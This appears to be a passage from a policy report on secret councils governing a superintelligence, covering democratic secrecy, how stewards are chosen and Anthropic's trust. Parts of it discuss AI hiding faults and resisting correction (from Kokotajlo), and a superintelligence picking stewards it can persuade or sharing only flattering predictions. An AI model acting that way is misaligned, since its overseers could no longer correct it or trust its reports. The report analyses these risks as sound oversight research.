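Few critics of secrecy want to abolish it, since democracies keep some secrets for good reasons, though their reasons for keeping others are disputed. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) gives the example of the British government, which refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, claiming that Cabinet government would not work without confidentiality.

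Citizens can't approve a particular secret in advance, because telling them about it would end it. As a compromise, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep that kind of secret was public. People can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked. They can also decide what officials may hide and for how long, and check afterwards whether officials kept to the rules. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), Pozen considers this the best democratic argument for state secrets. Officials are carrying out the people's wishes if the people knowingly gave them the power to keep certain secrets, and if they use that power faithfully and accept later review.

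*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, which revisits Thompson's defence, connects the problem to the idea that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that a law binds people because of who made it and how, whether or not they think it a good law. People could then be bound by decisions whose content they don't know, but only if they had some way to tell where those decisions came from, and people who have never heard of the council have none.

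### Deep and shallow secrets

Thompson's compromise works only if people know roughly what they are agreeing to. Pozen, an American legal scholar, measures this by a secret's depth, an idea he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if the public knows that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides the fact that there is anything to know. Most state secrets fall in between, and their depth depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they find out.

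Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Telling several Justice Department lawyers makes it shallower, even though the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the plot. Telling the public just after the killing makes little difference, since nobody can influence the decision by then. By the same reasoning, nine stewards from one company would keep a deeper secret than nine people with different professions and loyalties.

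How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have anticipated an atomic bomb. Similarly, a public that knows its government uses AI for national security has had no real warning of a superintelligence that steers humanity.

A shallow secret can still hide something terrible. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct by governments. But with a shallow secret, people at least know there is something to ask about.

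### Three versions of the council

How far Thompson's compromise could justify a stewardship council depends on what the public knows about it.

| Version | What the public knows | What it can approve in advance | What it can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public existence | The council and the system exist, and the stewards withhold information | The council's powers and its rules on secrecy | Demand disclosure and press for new rules |
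| Public mandate only | The law permits such a council for certain purposes, but nobody will confirm that one exists | The purposes and limits | Press for repeal, without knowing whether the council obeyed the law |
| Wholly unknown | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless somebody reveals it |

A publicly known council can come close to meeting Thompson's conditions. A legislature could define its powers in an open debate, publish the stewards' names and set a date for reviewing the secrets. But if the legislature could also dismiss the stewards, they would hold delegated authority and not be guardians in Dahl's sense. A publicly known council can also still keep deep secrets. Voters in *AI 2027* know that somebody oversees the AIs, but they celebrate a decoy treaty, so they have no reason to ask about the real one.

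If only the council's mandate is public, the arrangement resembles a Glomar response, in which a US agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a refusal can pass Kant's publicity test if the public has debated the permitted grounds for refusal and there are checks on their use. A law could similarly permit a hidden council to prevent attacks with engineered viruses for ten years, overseen by a court that knows everything about the council.

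Such a law would be hard to write. A mandate to "prevent catastrophes" would permit almost anything, while a precise one might reveal what the system does. Someone outside the council, perhaps a small group of legislators who receive secret briefings, would also have to check that it obeyed the law. Without that check, the voters' approval would have no effect on what the stewards did.

Nobody can authorise a wholly unknown council, even in general terms. The public could, in theory, vote today to permit any secret council created in the future, but Pozen compares a vote like this to a vote to give up voting. He sees it as an abandonment of self-rule, and argues that there may be no rational way to consent to future actions that one will know nothing about. Constitutions also constrain future voters, but those voters can read the constitution and campaign to change it.

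### Whether people would have agreed

People can authorise a decision only if they have a chance to accept or refuse it, and they have no such chance if they don't know there is anything to decide. The usual replies to this objection from ignorance offer a substitute for actual consent rather than deny the point.

One substitute is hypothetical consent, which allows a surgeon to operate on an unconscious accident victim who can't be asked but would obviously agree. The stewards could ask the public but have decided not to, and they have little evidence about what the answer would be. As Pozen points out, an official can't find out whether the public would approve of a deep secret without revealing enough to make it much shallower.

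A superintelligence could weaken the second point, because it might predict the result of a referendum very accurately without anyone holding one. The prediction would be useful evidence about what people want, but it wouldn't give the stewards permission, just as a bank that correctly predicts you would accept a loan still can't start charging you interest. If the prediction was that people would agree, the stewards also couldn't justify secrecy by fear of refusal, and if it was that people would refuse, they couldn't claim hypothetical consent.

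The other substitute is consent after the fact. Pozen mentions a surprise birthday party, a deep secret that hardly anyone objects to. The guest finds out within days and can ask her friends never to do it again. A more serious example is the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. It met behind closed doors, which James Madison thought left the delegates free to change their minds. But the finished text became public before it took effect, and the states debated it and could have rejected it.

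A council that revealed itself after thirty years would be asking people to approve decisions they could no longer undo. Many of those affected would be dead, and the rest would have formed their opinions in a world the council had shaped. They might be grateful and forgive the stewards, but that wouldn't show that the stewards had authority at the time. The promise to reveal everything later is also easy to break or postpone. According to *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the United States takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document.

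Pozen concludes that the best remaining argument for deep secrecy is necessity. Officials may sometimes have to break the rules of democracy to preserve it, and he treats this as a lesser evil, not as something the people have authorised. This argument could excuse a hidden council only if the secrecy is necessary.

### What the technology requires and what people choose

Dahl used nuclear weapons to test guardianship, and they are also a good test of claims about necessity. Sterre van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, separates the limits on democracy that the weapons themselves create from those that result from a chosen strategy.

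Some of the limits are unavoidable. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to take part, but a handful of people can fight a nuclear war in minutes. Such a war may also destroy the courts and elections that would hold them responsible.

Other limits depend on what a government thinks its strategy requires. Nuclear states let one leader order a launch mainly so that they can retaliate before enemy missiles arrive. A state that planned to retaliate days or weeks later, as India does, could involve more people. A first strike needn't be so rushed either. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to launch one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe.

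Van Buuren puts most nuclear secrecy in the chosen category. Governments have good reasons to hide bomb designs and the weak points of their arsenals, but nobody can say how much secrecy is enough, so it spreads. The United States declared all information about building nuclear weapons "born secret", even if it came from unclassified sources. American officials also denied accidents and understated costs. France appears to have plans for an unelected "anonymous provincial" to take over launch decisions in a war. Keeping this person's identity secret protects them from attack, but it also prevents anyone from holding them accountable.

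The hardest case is a nuclear bluff. Citizens may want their government to threaten retaliation but never carry it out, and the threat stops working if they debate this openly. Thompson's compromise doesn't help much, because admitting that the government may be bluffing weakens the threat almost as much as admitting that it won't strike. Van Buuren still counts the bluff as a choice, because a state could instead rely on the mere existence of its weapons to frighten enemies.

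Any government that had a guardian superintelligence would probably need to keep its weights and security secret, much as governments keep bomb designs secret. Hiding the system's existence to avoid a race depends on an assumption about rivals that might be false. Hiding it to preserve people's feeling of control does require total secrecy, but only because somebody chose that goal for them. The secrecy that makes consent impossible is therefore mostly a strategic choice, and the people who made it should have to defend it with evidence.

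Citizens who knew all about a superintelligence might still be unable to stop it. Like a nuclear arsenal, it might act too fast for any legislature to respond, need very few people to operate it, and cause changes that nobody could reverse. But disclosure would give citizens the chance to refuse or set limits before anyone gave it that power.

### Kokotajlo on training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo applied similar reasoning to real AI companies in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He expected that, by default, companies would keep the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) a closely guarded secret for some months. He guessed that they already waited about three to nine months to announce new capabilities, and that their leaders would want to wait longer with AGI because they would fear public anger, faster competition and being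 shut down.

His safety argument is that too few people would be checking the AI. A few dozen would work out whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some faults cause an AI to hide them or resist correction, and in a very capable system a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that had the wrong goals while its overseers believed it had the right ones.

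His ethical argument assumes that this doesn't happen and that the AI is trustworthy. The same few people would then have unprecedented power. They might intend to share it, but worry that they would be put on trial for reckless decisions they had made, and ask their AIs how to avoid that. He also expected them to tell the President early. A President who already knew would probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor, whereas one who learned of the project from the whistleblower might shut it down.

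Kokotajlo once believed the opposite, that openness would start a race and that the safest course was for good people to build AGI first. He changed his mind partly because he came to think rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. He also expected China's government to find out whether or not the American public knew. He noted that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

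Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the weights stay secret but the public knows what the best systems can do. Companies would publish their internal models' scores and a written case for why their work is safe. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and let employees criticise the safety case in public. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the systems. He concedes that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and he isn't confident in the details.

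The security argument for secrecy is older. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 email that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer (quoted in Willison, 2024). If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. This is a reason to withhold methods, and Kokotajlo's compromise mostly allows that.

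A harder objection is that even the compromise would reveal a lot. High scores show rivals which research is worth copying and help them raise money, and rivals could train their own models on the outputs of any system they could use. Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for governments with good spies. It is weaker for smaller companies, which probably can't spy on their competitors as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. How much the disclosures would speed up these companies is an empirical question, and the answer could justify delaying the release of some technical details.

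It couldn't justify hiding who controls the system or what they use it for, which citizens would need to know in order to object. Under Kokotajlo's proposal citizens could object, but, as he admits, the same small group would still make the decisions.

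## Choosing the stewards

When a small group makes the decisions, its membership matters a great deal. The case for a stewardship council assumes that its members are well chosen, so whoever chooses them has to know which candidates are fit.

### Who picks the pickers

Imagine a panel interviewing two candidates. It asks whether the system should ever sacrifice some people to save many more. One candidate has thought hard about the question, and the other has rehearsed a fluent answer. The panel can tell them apart only if it has some moral understanding of its own, and then somebody must have made sure that the panel was fit. This leads to a regress:

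1. Only people who are themselves fit, or nearly so, can recognise who is fit to be a steward.
2. So whoever picks the stewards must be fit.
3. Somebody must have recognised that the pickers were fit.
4. That person must also have been fit, and so on without end.

Step 1 isn't true of every skill. Shaveko's physicists can certify one another partly because outsiders can see the results. Someone who knows no physics can still see whether a bridge stands up. Similarly, a panel could test a candidate's instrumental knowledge by asking for predictions and checking whether they come true.

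Moral understanding is harder to test, because people disagree about what a good result would be. Virtue is even harder to test. A panel can find out whether a candidate was honest as a judge or a hospital director, but not how she would behave if she controlled a superintelligence, since nobody has ever done so. The regress is therefore worst for moral understanding and virtue, the two qualifications that members of a directing council need most.

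Every political system ultimately relies on choosers whom nobody has vetted for wisdom. Democracies rely on voters, and accept this because voters can reverse a bad choice at the next election. For a secret council, the unvetted chooser is whoever founded it. Dahl observed that no regime had yet found a satisfactory way to pick guardians.

### Plato's fifty-year examination

Plato proposed choosing rulers by watching candidates for most of their lives. In Book III of the *Republic*, Socrates says that the rulers should be those who hold most firmly to the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. People can forget this conviction or be argued out of it without noticing, abandon it because of pain or grief, or be bewitched by pleasure or fear. He therefore wants examiners to test the young against all these pressures, much as trainers lead colts towards loud noises to see whether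 they take fright. Only those who pass as children, as youths and as adults may rule.

Book VII adds a curriculum, which is open to women as well as men:

| Age | What the candidates do |
|---|---|
| Childhood | Poetry, music and some mathematics, taught as play |
| Late teens | Two or three years of physical training |
| 20 to 30 | Mathematics, astronomy and the theory of harmony, for those who pass a first selection |
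| 30 to 35 | Dialectic, the philosophical examination of basic assumptions, for those who pass a second |
| 35 to 50 | Military commands and other offices, while examiners watch whether they stand firm |
| From 50 | Philosophy, with turns at governing and at training successors |

Plato keeps dialectic from the young because they treat argument as a game and enjoy refuting people. He also thinks a city is governed best when its rulers are least eager to rule, so he wants rulers who would rather do something else.

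This is a better test than an interview. A candidate can fake good character for an afternoon much more easily than for thirty years, and fifteen years in junior offices would reveal a good deal about how she handles power. But people choosing a council in response to a sudden advance in AI couldn't wait that long, and would have to rely on candidates' existing records. The trials also involve much less power than the office. An official who never took a bribe as a harbour master might still give in to much larger temptations.

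Plato doesn't escape the regress either, because his examiners are guardians who passed the same examination. To start the system, he supposes that true philosophers somehow come to power, send everyone over ten to the countryside and bring up the remaining children themselves. He doesn't explain how anyone would know that these first rulers were true philosophers.

### Popper's two objections

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this scheme in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His first objection is that institutions are bad at picking outstanding leaders. He thought intellectual excellence depended on independence and a readiness to criticise, whereas people in authority tend to prefer candidates who believe what they are told and respond to their influence. Selection therefore rewards conformity, and a longer process gives those in authority more chances to remove anyone original.

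A panel could try to correct for this by seeking people with a record of dissent, such as an engineer who once exposed her employer's faked safety tests. A publicly known body could well benefit from having her, but a secret council has a strong reason to reject her, because she has shown that she will go to the newspapers when she thinks something is wrong. The council needs people who will object to the system's mistakes, but the need for secrecy gives it a reason to choose people who keep quiet. Some people will argue fiercely in private and never talk outside, but they are harder to find, and such a steward can do little if the rest of the council ignores her.

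Popper's second objection is to the question "Who should rule?" Plato asked it, and later thinkers gave answers such as the people, the best or the working class. Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and that it would be foolish to base a political system on the hope of finding excellent ones. He wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Democracy's main merit, in his view, is that it lets people dismiss a government without bloodshed.

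A defender of the council can reply that dismissal comes too late if a bad ruler with a superintelligence can do irreversible harm in a week. That is a fair point, and it makes selection more important for this office than for most. But it also makes a single mistake in selection more harmful. Unless somebody has a nearly perfect way of choosing stewards, Popper's question of how to limit the damage bad rulers can do still needs an answer.

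### Four methods under secrecy

Even if the aim is only to choose stewards reasonably well, the four common methods all depend, to different degrees, on the public knowing that the office exists.

| Method | Who decides | Must the public know about the office? | Main weakness in a secret council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the founders | The people who built or first controlled the system | No | Nobody outside can object to the names |
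| Co-optation | The existing stewards | No | Members tend to choose people like themselves |
| Election | Voters | Yes | Nobody can vote for an office they have never heard of |
| Lot | Chance | Not for the draw itself, but to check that it was fair | Outsiders can't tell a fair draw from a rigged one |

Appointment by the founders is quick, and the founders understand the system better than anyone else. They are also likely to choose people they already know and agree with. Co-optation, in which existing members choose new ones, has worked reasonably well for learned academies such as Britain's Royal Society. But the fellows of an academy publish their work, so outsiders can see when it keeps electing mediocre people. Co-optation also can't provide the first members, so a council that uses it has to choose them another way.

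An election needs voters who know what they are voting for. A partial substitute is to give seats to people who already hold elected office, as in *AI 2027*, where the President sits on the committee. Voters would then have chosen some of the stewards, but for other reasons. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her tax policy has expressed no opinion about whether she should command a superintelligence, and can't judge at the next election how well she did it.

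The founders could instead choose the stewards by lot. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and Venice combined lots with votes to choose its head of state. A random draw doesn't require anyone to recognise wisdom, so it avoids the regress, but its supporters would have to give up the claim that the stewards are specially qualified. It would also bring in people whose lives are very different from the founders', which would help address Mill's worry about rulers who never see a question through a worker's eyes.

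Insiders could secretly draw names from a population register, but they would have to tell each person something about the job before she could accept it. If one in ten accepts, filling nine seats means approaching about ninety people, and the eighty-one who decline would know at least part of the secret. The insiders could also redraw until they got names they liked, and nobody outside could tell. The rulers in Plato's Republic secretly rig marriage lotteries in much the same way.

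This leaves a wholly secret council with only appointment and co-optation, the two methods by which insiders choose insiders. If the public knows that the council exists but not what it does, elections and fair lotteries become possible. Voters would still have little evidence of how well the stewards were doing, but they could judge the candidates' characters and earlier careers.

### If the superintelligence chooses

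A defender of the council might prefer to let the system choose the stewards. It could read everything a candidate had written, compare her with millions of other people and predict how she would behave under pressure. It would have no friends to favour. If it is as capable as the case for a council supposes, it would probably predict people's behaviour much better than any human panel.

But the council exists because the system might be wrong in a way it can't detect, and the same error could affect its choice of stewards. Suppose it gives too little weight to privacy. When it looks for people with good judgement, it will tend to favour candidates who agree with it about hard cases, including those that involve privacy. It will then appoint nine people who see nothing wrong with reading everyone's messages. This involves no deception, and all nine may be intelligent and honest, but they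 have the same blind spot as the system they are supposed to check.

A system that did want to avoid correction could choose stewards it expected to persuade, which would be much worse. In either case, its skill at predicting people makes the problem more serious. A director who picks the company's auditor may misjudge the candidates and end up with a strict one, but a superintelligence would seldom make that mistake.

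Letting the system choose the stewards doesn't end the regress either, because somebody still has to know that the system is fit to choose. If people already knew that, they would have much less need for a council.

A council that knows about the system is especially exposed to being chosen by it, because a system that nobody commands may be able to decide whom to tell. Stewards chosen in this way could still be useful as advisers, for example by telling the system how a plan would feel to the people affected. To keep the council somewhat independent, the system's makers could fix a rule for choosing stewards before they turn it on, or let it investigate candidates' pasts while humans make the choice. Even a power to reject candidates would give the system a lot of influence. With unlimited rejections, it could wait for the candidates it wanted.

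### A screen that is right nine times in ten

How well a selection procedure works depends on the candidates as well as on its accuracy. Suppose some candidates are honest and the rest are power-seekers who want to use the office for themselves. A panel's screen passes 90 percent of the honest candidates and 10 percent of the power-seekers, which would be an impressive result for any test of character.

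If 5 percent of the candidates are power-seekers, their share among those who pass is:

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.860 ≈ 0.6 percent

The chance that a council of nine includes at least one power-seeker is then 1 − (1 − 0.0058)⁹, or about 5 percent. Now suppose the office attracts power-seekers until they make up 30 percent of the candidates, while the screen stays as good as before. Their share of those who pass rises to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5 percent, and the chance that at least one gets a seat rises to about 34 percent.

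| Power-seekers the screen wrongly passes | Chance of at least one among nine, if they are 5% of candidates | The same, if they are 30% of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (no screen) | 37% | 96% |
| 50% | 23% | 85% |
| 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4% |

The screen has to become about ten times better at catching power-seekers just to make up for the worse pool.

Secrecy helps here because people can't scheme to get an office they have never heard of. But the candidates for a secret council would mostly come from the company or government that runs the system, and some of them will have sought those jobs because they wanted power. Outsiders who work out that the council exists may also be unusually keen to join it. A lottery keeps people from putting themselves forward, which is presumably what Plato wanted from his reluctant rulers. Without screening, though, even a pool with 5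 percent power-seekers gives a 37 percent chance of seating at least one, so it would be best to draw lots first and screen afterwards.

One power-seeker among nine stewards may not be a disaster. If the council decides by majority, power-seekers need five seats to control it, and with the 30 percent pool and the original screen, the chance of that is about 1 in 50,000. But that figure assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent. They won't be if all nine candidates learned the same answers from the same coach, or if the first stewards choose the others, since a power-seeker who gets in early can then vote for allies.

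These figures are invented. Nobody knows how well any panel can detect people who would abuse a superintelligence, because nobody has had the chance to abuse one. The example also treats character as fixed, whereas Acton warned that office changes people who were honest when they took it.

### Swedish elections and Chinese promotions

Defenders of rule by the wise often assume that elections produce mediocre leaders, or that voters can have able leaders only if they accept a narrow elite. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) tested both ideas using Swedish government records on local and national politicians. It measured ability by the intelligence and leadership tests that young men took when called up for military service, and by how much people earned compared with others of similar age, education and occupation.

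"Who Becomes a Politician?", a study of Sweden, found that elected politicians were, on average, clearly more intelligent and better leaders than the people they represented. Family background didn't explain this difference. Politicians also came fairly evenly from families of all incomes and social classes, partly because those from poorer families were especially able. Swedish democracy seems to produce leaders who are both capable and representative.

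The study supports elections but isn't conclusive. Sweden is a rich country with little corruption, and its parties decide who appears on the ballot, so party selectors deserve some of the credit. Unlike the founders of a secret council, though, those selectors have to answer to voters if they choose badly. The tests also measured intelligence and leadership, not honesty, so an able power-seeker could have scored very well.

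China is the main example for those who want officials to select other officials. If the Communist Party promotes people for good performance, as Bell's defence of political meritocracy requires, insiders can apparently choose well without elections. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found some evidence of such promotion in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*. From 1979 to 1995, provincial leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

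Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They studied the ranks of Central Committee members, the party's national elite, and found no evidence that the party had rewarded economic growth at any of its congresses since the reforms began. Ties to top leaders helped officials rise, as did education and higher tax revenue in their provinces.

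Later work partly reconciles these results. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that growth helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they had connections to top leaders. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones. If both findings hold, the party seems to judge county officials partly by results but to rely more on personal ties for higher officials.

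A stewardship council would be at the very top of the hierarchy, where the evidence for promotion by merit is weakest. There would also be no measure of its performance as simple as economic growth. A county leader's superiors can compare her county with a hundred others, but there would be only one council, and it would have no public record.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI company Anthropic already has a small body of trustees who are supposed to look after humanity's interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, Anthropic argued that this wasn't enough, because the law allowed directors to consider the public but only shareholders could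 elect, remove or sue them. So it created a trust with five members who have no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust a special class of stock with the power to choose a growing number of directors.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. It looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits, which are quite close to Dahl's three qualifications. Trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee, Anthropic said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has at least some say in choosing the people who oversee it.

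The trustees' main power is to elect and remove a majority of the board. They also advise the company and receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's securities filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. By this report's definitions, the trust is neither a directing council nor an informed one, since it chooses the people who supervise the AI's builders.

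Using even this power took time. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now held most of the seats. But according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That ended the majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break most ties.

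*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four members of the trust as of October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and is the only one left of the original five; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it, even if she owns none of its shares.

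These people are distinguished, but that doesn't show they are the right choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety. Their experience may still be useful, since a former central banker knows a lot about institutions that must resist political and financial pressure.

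Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, states that the trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of directors. The seven co-founders get a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

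Public shareholders get the rest of the vote, which will rarely decide anything. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, a sale of about $81 billion. Trading began the next day, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was the largest stock market debut ever. Buyers of those shares have almost no say in choosing the directors and none in choosing the trustees.

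The trust's independence in a serious conflict is less certain. The 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified them by calling the trust an experiment that might need correcting. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already warned that the trust has to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its rules could leave it weak in practice even if nobody intended that.

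Some of those rules were not public. Shortly before the filing, loops noted that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could appoint. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque and said its provisions were undisclosed.

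In the filing, Anthropic also gives a modern answer to Plato's question. It describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. They may well be, but they founded and lead the company that is vouching for them, so the regress stops with the founders, as it would in a secret council. But Anthropic had to make the claim in a public document, with the names attached, which let outsiders respond in ways they could not with a hidden council. Mowshowitz could object to the trustees' backgrounds, loops could ask for the missing agreements, and a legislature that disliked the arrangement could change the law.

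## Verifying the stewards and the system

Even well-chosen stewards make mistakes, so the public needs a way to check their work. The stewards also need a separate way to check the superintelligence.

Suppose the system warns nine stewards of a banking crash and advises them to let one small bank fail now, and they agree. To check the stewards, the public would need to know about this decision and what the system had told them. If the council is secret, the bank's customers will blame its managers, and nobody will ask the stewards to explain themselves. The stewards, in turn, could check the system only if they had some way to tell whether a crash was really coming. If the system understands finance far better than they do, they may be no better at judging its warning than the customers would be. Delegation normally works because people can monitor the agent they delegate to, but a superintelligence,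 as Rost notes, would understand its overseers far better than they understood it.

Secrecy prevents the public from checking the stewards, and the stewards may not be able to check a system so much more capable than they are. Secrecy also makes checking the system harder, because the stewards can't ask outside economists to assess an economic warning it gives.

### Recognising a skill one lacks

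In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real physician from an impostor without knowing medicine. Questioning them about medicine won't help somebody who can't tell whether the answers are right. Socrates concludes that an expert in any art can recognise only other experts in the same art. If that were entirely true, the stewards could never verify a superintelligence, but patients could never have good reason to trust a doctor either.

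The philosopher Alvin Goldman is less pessimistic in *Experts* (2001). He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, as a juror must when two engineers give different explanations for a collapsed bridge. The juror can't assess claims about metal fatigue, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could give the juror good reason to think one engineer knows more. A steward is worse off than the juror, because a steward has only one expert to consult, the superintelligence. No outside expert knows what answers it has given, and only the stewards can check its record.

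| Evidence | What it requires | Does it survive for the stewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides | A rival who can answer back | Partly. They can check the steps they understand |
| Agreement from other experts | Experts who reached their views at least partly independently | No. Nobody comparable exists |
| Ratings and credentials | People who are able to assess the expert | Mostly not. Developers can test only the abilities they know how to measure |
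| Interests and biases | Knowledge of what might distort the expert's judgement | Partly. They may know how developers trained the system, but not everything it learned |
| Track record | Past answers that a novice can now check | Yes, for questions that events have settled |

Goldman thinks a juror can learn something from a debate between two engineers without following the technical points. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. He warns that a quick and smooth manner is much weaker evidence, since a witness can be coached to have one. A superintelligence would presumably be quick and smooth about everything, and without a rival of similar ability to raise objections, the stewards might never see it fail to answer one.

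Agreement is worth less than it seems. Suppose expert X believes some claim. The strength of this as evidence depends on how much more likely X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, a novice should multiply that strength by:

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

When X is a guru and Y a disciple who repeats whatever the guru says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats only 80 percent of what X says, as long as Y is equally likely to repeat X when X is right and when X is wrong. Asking a thousand copies of the superintelligence would be much like asking a thousand disciples. An outsider who somehow found out that all nine stewards agreed with the system would also learn little from their agreement if the stewards had formed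 their opinions by listening to it.

Biases can be easier for a novice to spot. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that fact without medical training. Stewards could likewise ask who trained the system and what the trainers rewarded it for, although the trainers may not know all the biases that resulted.

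Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing there on that day will be able to see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can recognise her expertise without learning astronomy. Stewards could test the system in the same way by recording its predictions and waiting. A directing council could choose the questions, but an informed council would have to use whatever predictions the system shared, and the system could easily build a good record by choosing which ones to share.

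The public can't use any of the five kinds of evidence to judge a wholly secret council. Even if it knows who the stewards are, it can't see their decisions, so it has no track record to judge them by, and Goldman considers track records the most promising kind of evidence.

### What a forecasting record shows

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years tracking the accuracy of political experts' predictions. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75 percent, by 1.75 to 3.25 percent, or by more. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and Tetlock later compared their ratings with what happened.

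Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the number of predictions at about 29,000, while a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361, probably because it counts each prediction's three ratings separately. According to the review, about 15 percent of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of their "sure things" didn't. Tetlock writes in *Who is good?* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. In *How to see the future and know it when you see it*, Tetlock and Gardner call random guessing the "dart-throwing chimp" baseline and note that some people can't beat it.

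Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that non-experts did even worse than the experts, so these results don't show that expertise is worthless. Simple algorithms, however, did better than the experts. A defender of the council could find this encouraging, because it suggests that a machine can forecast better than distinguished people. It is less encouraging about the stewards, whom the founders would probably choose partly for being distinguished.

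Tetlock's later work had more encouraging results. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions about world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the official control group by about 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said this was far better than IARPA had thought possible. He attributed the team's success to finding the right people, training them, letting them interact, and using an algorithm that combined their forecasts and made the result more extreme.

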